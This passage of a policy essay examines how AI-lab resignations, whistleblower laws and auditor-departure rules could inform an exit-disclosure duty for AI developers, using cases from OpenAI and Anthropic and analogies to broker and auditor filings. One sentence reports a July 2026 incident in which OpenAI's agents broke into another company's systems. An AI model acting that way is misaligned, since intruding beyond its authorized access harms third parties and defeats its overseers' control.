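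New York's highest court removed this risk in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007). MetLife had written that a broker appeared to have broken its rules on speculative insurance sales and might have been an accessory to money laundering. The court held that statements on the form are absolutely privileged, because firms must file it and regulators use it to start investigations. A California appeals court had reached a similar result in 2005. Courts in some other states, including Florida, have granted only a qualified privilege.

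### The case for limiting immunity

Absolute immunity encourages firms to report well-founded suspicions, but it also protects false accusations, which firms have reasons to make. A damaging form can discourage clients from following a broker who leaves, and a firm can also use the form to punish an employee who complained. In 2016, NPR's *Planet Money* reported on former Wells Fargo employees who said they had objected to the bank's sales practices and then found damaging statements on their forms. If such employees can't sue, colleagues who see what happened to them may keep quiet about misconduct.

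A qualified privilege would let brokers sue over deliberate lies while still protecting honest mistakes. But a firm can win such a case and still pay heavily to defend it. In 1998, FINRA's predecessor proposed a compromise for arbitration, which the SEC never approved. A broker would have needed clear and convincing evidence that the firm knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

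FINRA's arbitrators can order the removal of a defamatory explanation from a broker's record without awarding damages. A firm that risks only a correction has much less reason to be vague, and the broker can still clear his name. But he may have been out of work for a year or more by then, so there is a strong case for allowing damages when the firm knowingly lied.

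## What departures from AI developers have disclosed so far

When a researcher leaves an AI developer, nobody has to file a form or publish a reason, so outsiders know only what the person chooses to tell them, usually on social media or in a newspaper essay. Several people have explained why they left since 2024, but most gave opinions about their employer's priorities and little evidence that outsiders could check. The best-documented disclosure concerned the contracts OpenAI used to keep departing staff quiet.

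| Departure | Main claim about the company | What outsiders could check | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Staff who refused to promise silence could lose equity they had earned. | The contracts, which journalists obtained | It apologized and dropped the terms. |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety, and his team was short of computing power. | OpenAI's earlier public promise of computing power | Its chief executive agreed that it had more to do. |
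| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | None that was specific | Nothing | It thanked him and said he was not its head of safety. |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would tempt the company to break its own rules. | Whether OpenAI keeps its promises about ads | It did not comment immediately. |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The company was racing to build superintelligence. | Little, although two colleagues publicly agreed with parts of it | It did not comment immediately. |
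| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | The company's culture was too careless for the systems it builds. | Whether it employs safety experts from fields such as aviation | It said it holds models back when necessary. |

### How OpenAI used equity to enforce silence

Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024 and explained that he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. On May 11 he added that he had refused to sign an exit agreement.

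AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests in stages and then normally belongs to the employee. OpenAI's agreements asked people to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing vested equity.

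Kokotajlo said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which means he expected his refusal to leave the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

The secrecy clause made other former employees' silence misleading. Outsiders can disregard a lack of complaints if they know that a company has paid its former staff to keep quiet. Until May 2024 they did not know this about OpenAI, so departures without criticism could look mildly reassuring. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

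The news site Vox published the terms on May 17. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he had not known that the company could take back vested equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the terms. OpenAI told former staff that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements and dropped them too.

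When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, though he lost nothing in the end if OpenAI has kept its word. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about safety at OpenAI.

OpenAI's changes did not remove the confidentiality duties that employees accept when they join. Kokotajlo said these duties left him "still not completely free to speak." In June 2024 he could write that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly, but he could not publish internal documents to show why. A lawyer's noisy withdrawal also leaves out the facts, but a bank that receives one can refuse to lend until it gets answers. The public, by contrast, can't make an AI developer hand over its test results.

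### Claims about what a company did

Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

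Leike's complaint about computing power was the most useful part of his statement, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Later in May, Fortune reported from unnamed sources that the team never received it. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, which is closer to a confirmation than a denial. Leike did not mention giving up any equity. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him some interest in criticizing OpenAI, though he complained before his move became public.

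Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. CNN reported that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes Hitzig's objection that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

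Her claim was specific, but it was a prediction about what OpenAI would do later. Outsiders can test part of it without confidential information by watching whether the ads stay labeled, but they would find it harder to tell whether an advertiser had influenced an answer.

Robinson's job was the closest to an auditor's. During three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches and of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too risky to release. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

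Some of Robinson's evidence was already public, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He added an insider's observation that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe (in an extract quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). OpenAI could disprove the broader point by naming a few such people, without revealing trade secrets. Its published reply instead described its safeguards and its willingness to pause training. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism correct.

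An auditor who resigns can withdraw an earlier opinion, but press accounts of Robinson's essay do not mention him disowning any of the 12 safety reports. Readers therefore learned that he distrusted the process, but not whether a particular report was wrong. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. That may explain why the essay reached so many people, but it has little bearing on whether his claims were true.

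### Warnings about the whole industry

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because their competitors would be less careful.

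This is mainly a claim about competition among AI developers. If every leading company is racing, a worried researcher could resign from any of them, so a resignation doesn't help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one. It could still matter to lawmakers deciding whether to regulate them all.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, although he expected competitive pressure would lead it to cut corners. He had just left in protest, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but he had worked there for only four months.

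Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, while keeping equity in OpenAI. As he pointed out, this makes it less likely that his warning was meant to promote Anthropic. But he would have lost the unvested equity even if he had said nothing when he left, whereas Kokotajlo risked losing equity he had already earned because he refused to stay silent.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond. Two Anthropic team leaders responded in their own posts. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who said he spoke only for himself, wrote that the more senior employees were more concerned. Outsiders learned more about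 Anthropic from Hubinger, who had stayed at the company and said it lacked a plan, than from Coxon's post.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the heads of AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown. The size of the reaction does not measure how much people learned, and the same is true of share price reactions when an auditor resigns.

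Sharma's resignation in February 2026 was harder to interpret. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and his two-page letter warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say who had acted against which values. He planned to study poetry after leaving. Anthropic told CNN that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

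Sharma published a letter, but it gave outsiders little more information than a silent exit would have. He may have meant only that the work no longer suited him, or he may have had a serious complaint that he was not free to describe.

### The people outsiders don't hear from

Publicly explained departures are a small and unrepresentative sample. Anthropic reportedly has about 5,300 employees (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). If 3% of them left in a year, that would be about 160 people, and Sharma and Coxon would make up little more than 1% of that group.

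People who leave AI developers are more likely to publish their reasons if they feel strongly, can risk offending future employers in the industry, and have an audience. Published accounts therefore probably overstate how alarmed the typical leaver is, but they also leave out people with serious concerns who can't risk speaking.

Some people who leave quietly explain themselves later. Zarkesh (2026), who had led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, a critique of the company, on November 26, about three months after leaving. The letter cites decisions that outsiders can look up. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, and had reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", an option that lets business customers use its models without the company storing their data. Zarkesh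 argues that the desire to stay ahead of less trusted competitors made such compromises easy to justify, but also credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators and delaying a major training run.

Zarkesh left the company with doubts that grew much stronger over hundreds of conversations outside it. A statement written on the last day would have been milder and perhaps a more accurate record of why Zarkesh resigned. The letter Zarkesh wrote later was better argued, but it mixed the original reasons with conclusions reached after leaving.

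Other employees object but stay. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 calling for a right to warn the public, four of the anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios that autumn about disputes inside the two companies over whether to keep training more powerful models. A count of resignations would have missed nearly all of this concern.

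Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a lot, partly because AI companies fear losing people they need. An employee who persuades the company to fix a problem has no reason to resign over it, so public resignations overrepresent the arguments that staff lost.

Employees who stay and object risk being fired, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. It also said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

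In early October, OpenAI fired three researchers who had worked on safety and alignment, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. All three had recently posted about AI risk, and one, Tomek Korbak, had written that he was glad to be allowed to criticize his employer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* adds that the alleged violations included passing material to an outside safety organization. Nobody has published the material, so the public can't judge whether these were serious leaks or a pretext.

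Silence from departing staff is also more reassuring at some companies than at others. AIWI reports that in January 2026 an index by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for explicitly stating that its contracts can't stop staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. Two co-founders of xAI left within two days in February 2026 with friendly farewells. Their silence is less reassuring than it would be at a company that had clearly told staff they were free to speak.

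Outsiders also cannot assume that each public resignation is independent evidence. Suppose one resignation triples the odds that a company has a serious safety problem. Five independent resignations would multiply the odds by 243. If the last four people resigned only because the first had made it easier, all five together would only triple them. The real cases lie in between. Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", but he also had his own evidence.

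### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that these laws did not help the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Newer laws and proposals partly fill this gap.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Status |
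|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors, in any industry | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
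| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Not passed |

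SB 53 protects employees who report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues who can investigate. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone build a biological weapon and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

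SB 53 would have given little protection to most of the people in this section. Coxon and Zarkesh did not hold the kind of job it covers, and Hitzig was concerned about advertising, which is not a catastrophic risk. Sharma and Robinson probably did hold such jobs, but the act does not protect a letter on X or an essay in a magazine. People who explain their departure in public still depend on leaving out confidential information and on their former employer choosing not to act against them.

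New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section. Unlike SB 53, the state's general labor law covers staff in any role who report a danger to public safety. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body, but not to the press.

The EU directive protects some public disclosures, mainly when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the disclosure must concern a breach of the law, and an employee in California may not be able to rely on European protection.

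Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. According to AIWI, it would prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to block protected reports and would let employees take retaliation claims to federal court. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on November 5. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI.

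Congress could also replace the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections for employees survive.

None of the laws in the table requires a company or an employee to report a departure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. If they did, Item 5.02 of Form 8-K would require them to announce when a director or one of a few top officers left. A head of safety who was not among those officers could still leave without any filing.

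## How an exit-disclosure duty for AI developers could work

An exit-disclosure duty would require AI developers to report when certain people leave and to give some explanation. The idea appears to have attracted little published discussion. The best-known proposals would instead make it safer for insiders to speak. The Institute for Law & AI traces the "right to warn" letter of 2024 partly to OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections for staff and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators. But people who are free to speak can still leave without saying why, and outsiders then have to guess what their silence means.

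Outside evaluators and employees need different rules. An outside evaluator does much the same job as a financial auditor, and the public may be waiting for its report. Safety staff are employees, and they rarely sign anything the public relies on.

### When an outside auditor leaves

Three states have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

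Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own published safety framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. The lead auditor signs a report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

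The Act does not mention auditors that resign or are dismissed. Suppose an auditor starts work in March 2029 and finds that the developer skipped tests its framework requires. In June, the auditor tells managers that it will report this. The developer dismisses it and hires another auditor, which takes a more lenient view and signs a favorable report in the autumn. The developer has had its annual audit and has no report from the dismissed auditor to publish. This is opinion shopping, the practice that led the SEC to write Item 304.

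The state could argue that publishing only the favorable report was misleading, since the Act bans materially misleading statements about compliance. But it would first have to learn that the developer had hired another auditor. An auditor that resigns late in the year has more leverage, because a developer that ends up without an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the law before.

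California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to create a system by 2028 for designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Each organization must report annually on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. These reports might show the loss of a large client, but perhaps a year late and without an explanation.

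AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their reports must describe any material gaps in their evidence or access, which is what outsiders would most want to know about an abandoned audit. But the report goes to the developer, and an auditor that quits halfway may never write one. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct by the auditor, but not those who report misconduct by the developer.

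Neither California law specifies what happens when an auditor quits or loses the job. But AB 1405 lets the agency adopt regulations and further professional standards, so California may be able to require a departure notice without passing another law.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

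According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. These terms would probably let METR explain a resignation while it still had the right to publish. The news reports do not mention whether METR would keep that right if it left early or Anthropic ended its access.

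Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio quit because Anthropic had withheld data, it might need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't dismiss an inspector, because inspectors work for the government, while embedded evaluators depend on an invitation from the company.

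Some evaluators also depend on the developer for business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Singer Hutner's dependence on OPM supports their argument, because an evaluator in that position is less likely to resign, although its resignation would be a stronger warning.

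Even an acknowledgment that a review has started would help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several levels of disclosure. The lowest, apart from none, is to acknowledge that a review occurred. If a developer acknowledges a review only when it is finished, nobody outside will notice one that stopped halfway.

### Two model duties

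The duties in the table are illustrations built from the rules for auditors, directors and brokers, and do not come from any bill.

| | Outside auditors and evaluators | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The work ends before the final report, or either side declines to renew it. | The employee leaves the company or moves to a job outside safety. |
| Covered roles | Anyone with nonpublic access to a large developer's models or records for the purpose of assessing catastrophic risk | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, whatever their job title |
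| Speaker | The developer and the evaluator, separately | The developer, which reports basic facts. The employee may also answer a short questionnaire. |
| Recipient | A regulator, which publishes both statements without trade secrets or hazardous details | A regulator, in confidence. It publishes yearly totals. |
| Content | Who ended the work, what is unfinished, and the evaluator's answers to four questions | The job, the date and the type of departure. The employee can report a specific concern about the company, a general concern about AI, or neither. |
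| Deadline | Four business days, and always before the release of a model the evaluator was assessing | 30 days for the developer. The employee may answer immediately or at any time within a year. |
| Reply | Each side may answer the other within ten business days. | The developer may respond before the regulator reaches any conclusion. |
| Immunity | No liability for the evaluator's statements, even under a confidentiality agreement, unless it knew they were false | The same for the employee, who also can't lose equity for answering |

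The evaluator would answer yes or no to each of these questions:

1. Did the developer withhold information or access that you needed?
2. Did you stop trusting what the developer told you?
3. Did you disagree about a finding, a redaction or the scope of the work, even if you later settled it?
4. Have you stopped standing behind anything you published earlier?

Unlike Item 304, these questions would also cover suspicions that the evaluator never raised with the company. The fourth question would let an evaluator disaffirm its earlier work, as a lawyer can.

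Safety staff need a lighter duty than auditors because their departures are usually much weaker signals of misconduct. They change jobs for better pay, a shorter commute or a more interesting project, and the company often doesn't need to replace them. When an auditor resigns, investors don't get a report they expected, whereas the public may never have heard of a safety researcher who leaves. An exception is an employee who led the writing of a published safety report, as David Robinson did at OpenAI. The questionnaire could ask such people whether they still stand behind the report.

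The definition of "specific concern" affects which safety policies companies adopt. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a whistleblower law limited to breaches of a company's own safety policy would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. Existing laws instead use tests based on how serious and likely the danger is. The questionnaire could borrow the test in the Illinois Act, which protects reports of a violation of the Act or of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. That would still include some breaches of company policy, because the Act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a company couldn't avoid disclosures about such breaches by having no policy, because the Act also requires each framework to cover ten topics.

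### Public filings, confidential filings and totals

A public filing lets customers, journalists and lawmakers respond without waiting for a regulator. It suits evaluators because they are organizations with a public role. For an individual employee, it could turn an ordinary job change into news, and the employee is likely to write something bland if they know future employers will read it.

Employees can be more specific in a confidential filing, because they can point the regulator to documents they could not publish. But, as with Section 10A, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has done anything.

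Published totals don't identify anyone if the numbers are large enough, but the numbers at a single developer will often be small. Small totals also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a developer averages two departures a year with a specific concern. It will have five or more in about one year in 19 by chance alone. If six developers each average two, at least one of them will reach five in more than a quarter of all years. Totals are therefore better for spotting a trend over several years than for judging one company in one year. To protect anonymity, the regulator would also have to combine very small groups, since colleagues could easily guess who had reported the only concern in a team of four.

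### Three invented departures

A biologist who tests whether AI models could help someone make a weapon leaves for a better-paid job at a drug company.

An engineer who tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks wants four more weeks before a release planned for June 15. Her managers overrule her, and she resigns on June 1.

A researcher resigns because he thinks every AI developer is moving too fast. He knows of nothing wrong at his own company.

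| | Public filing | Confidential filing | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better job offer | His name and old job, which reporters might treat as a warning | "Neither" | One more departure without a concern |
| Dispute over one release | Probably a vague reason, since she can't publish the test results | The title of the test report and the date her managers overruled her | One specific concern, published months after the release |
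| General alarm | An opinion he could have posted online anyway | "General concern", with nothing to investigate | One general concern |

The duty is most useful in the engineer's case, but only if the filing is confidential. The developer's notice isn't due until July 1, but she can answer on June 1, giving the regulator two weeks to ask for the test report. Illinois requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, so the regulator could compare the summary with the tests. Her resignation shows only that she disagreed, so the regulator might also find that another team had repeated her tests and that her managers had good reason to go ahead.

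If an outside firm had done the same tests and quit on June 1, the regulator would have received both statements by June 5 and published them before the release. Customers would know that the firm had quit before finishing its work, though they might not know what it had found.

The biologist's answer reveals almost nothing, as it should. The duty also adds little in the researcher's case, although lawmakers might take notice if the share of departures over general concerns rose from 5% to 30% across the industry. But some people with a specific complaint might choose "general concern" because it feels safer, so the regulator should not assume this answer rules out a problem at the company.

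### Objections to the duty

#### Compelled speech and privacy

Critics can object that the government should not force people to explain why they left a job, because the reason may be private, such as an illness, a divorce or a political belief. The US Constitution also limits the government's power to compel speech, and requiring people to state an opinion is harder to defend than requiring them to report a fact.

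The model duty for staff avoids most of this problem because employees can ignore the questionnaire. The developer reports only a job, a date and a type of departure, which is less than brokerage firms already report on Form U5. Because answering is voluntary, some people with serious concerns won't do it. The objection is weaker for evaluators, since they are organizations that chose this work and would know the rule before they began. A court might still object to making them explain a disagreement, and the yes-or-no questions would be easier to defend than a required written explanation.

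#### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A departure report could reveal how to misuse a model or how a competitor could copy it. Outside reviewers already create some of this risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data.

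A report can identify a document without repeating its contents, so the engineer would write that the regulator should read a certain test report without describing how the model broke into a server. The Illinois Act already exempts an auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests if the state obtains them. A developer could still use secrecy as an excuse to remove embarrassing passages from a public statement. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this by letting METR explain what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction.

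The regulator would also become a target for spies and hackers, so it should collect as little as possible in the first filing and inspect sensitive material at the developer's offices.

#### Standard answers and changed job titles

British auditors often give formulaic reasons for resigning, and evaluators might do the same. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for vagueness, because an evaluator that was denied access would have to say so or lie. But lawyers would soon work out how to answer "no" safely. An evaluator might decide, for example, that it had not "needed" the records it never received. The regulator would therefore have to question some evaluators about their answers, including some who reported no problem.

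A developer could also present a resignation as a redundancy, just as some auditor resignations appear as dismissals, or rename its safety team. The model duties apply however the relationship ends, so the label matters less. Each developer could also report its number of safety staff every year. If it started the year with 120, hired 20 and reported 18 departures, it should have 122 at the end. If it reported only 95, the regulator could ask what happened to the other 27.

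#### Retaliation and candor

An employee who reports a concern may still need a reference from their managers, or want to work for another developer that does business with them. Confidentiality helps, but the company can often guess who complained once the regulator asks for a particular document. A ban on retaliation works only if people can enforce it. According to Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. A departure rule would need to extend this right to people who have already left, and to evaluators that lose other work because of what they reported.

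Managers might respond to the duty by keeping likely critics out of meetings or putting less in writing. The same concern dominated the debate over noisy withdrawal by lawyers. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves in front of outside reviewers, but note that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior managers. A questionnaire for departing staff should do less harm than a reviewer who sits in on meetings, because California law already lets employees report the same dangers to the authorities, and Illinois law will from 2027.

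#### False alarms

People who leave in anger may exaggerate, and a regulator that receives many weak complaints may miss a serious one. Suppose that 100 safety staff leave AI developers in a year and five of them know of a serious problem. If the questionnaire's only question is whether safety concerns played a part in their departure, four of the five might say yes, but so might 16 of the others. The regulator would then have 20 cases to look into, and only four of them (20%) would come from people who knew of a serious problem.

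Now suppose it asks about a specific danger or violation that the regulator could check. Perhaps three of the five and one of the other 95 would say yes. The regulator would have four cases, 75% of them real. It would miss one more serious problem than before but would have time to investigate the four cases properly.

### Are whistleblower channels enough?

The strongest argument against an exit-disclosure duty for safety staff is that the disclosure would come too late. An employee who sees a danger can report it while still in the job, when the company can still fix the problem and the employee has access to the evidence. Worried employees who stay would never fill in an exit questionnaire.

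The channels for such reports are also improving. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for AI developers' staff to the California and EU rules, so employees can learn the basics without a lawyer. From 2027, large developers in Illinois must let safety staff report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't see reports that accuse them. Employees can also call a state hotline, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

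Someone who has clear evidence but has used none of these channels may not answer a questionnaire honestly either. On this view, the duty would mostly produce paperwork about people who left for better jobs.

Supporters can reply that some people who would never decide to accuse an employer as whistleblowers might still answer a routine question that every departing employee gets. A questionnaire also makes an absence of reported concerns more informative. If 90 of 100 departing employees answer and none reports a specific concern, that is mildly reassuring, whereas an absence of whistleblower reports could mean that people were afraid. The Illinois Act's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, so people who speak up only after they leave may not have its protection.

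These advantages are modest, and nobody has tested how many people would respond. A state could start with a voluntary questionnaire and drop it if few people responded. The case for a duty on evaluators is much stronger, because the Illinois and California whistleblower rules protect developers' employees but not the outside firms that assess developers. An audit firm that stops working for a developer in Illinois may have no protected way to tell the state why.

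### Who would act on the information?

When a listed company's auditor resigns, investors can sell their shares. But many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have no public share price yet. At a company as large as Google or Meta, one safety researcher's departure is unlikely to affect the share price.

Others could act on a disclosure, but each has limits. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides the possible recipients into the employer, the government and the public. The board could delay a release or ask why three evaluators had left in two years, if managers don't control it. Business customers could postpone a contract until a new evaluator had finished the work. A replacement evaluator could ask the previous one what went wrong before taking the job, as auditors do, and private investors could ask the same question before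 investing more. Lawmakers could use the yearly totals, which Illinois could include in the annual report on AI safety incidents that it must publish from 2029.

The regulator would have the most information but little power. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Act gives the state no power to stop a release, so a state agency that heard from the engineer on June 1 could only ask questions and perhaps seek a penalty later.

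Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further. He wants qualified third parties to test advanced models and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw any that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An agency with that power could hold back the June 15 release until it had read the engineer's tests.
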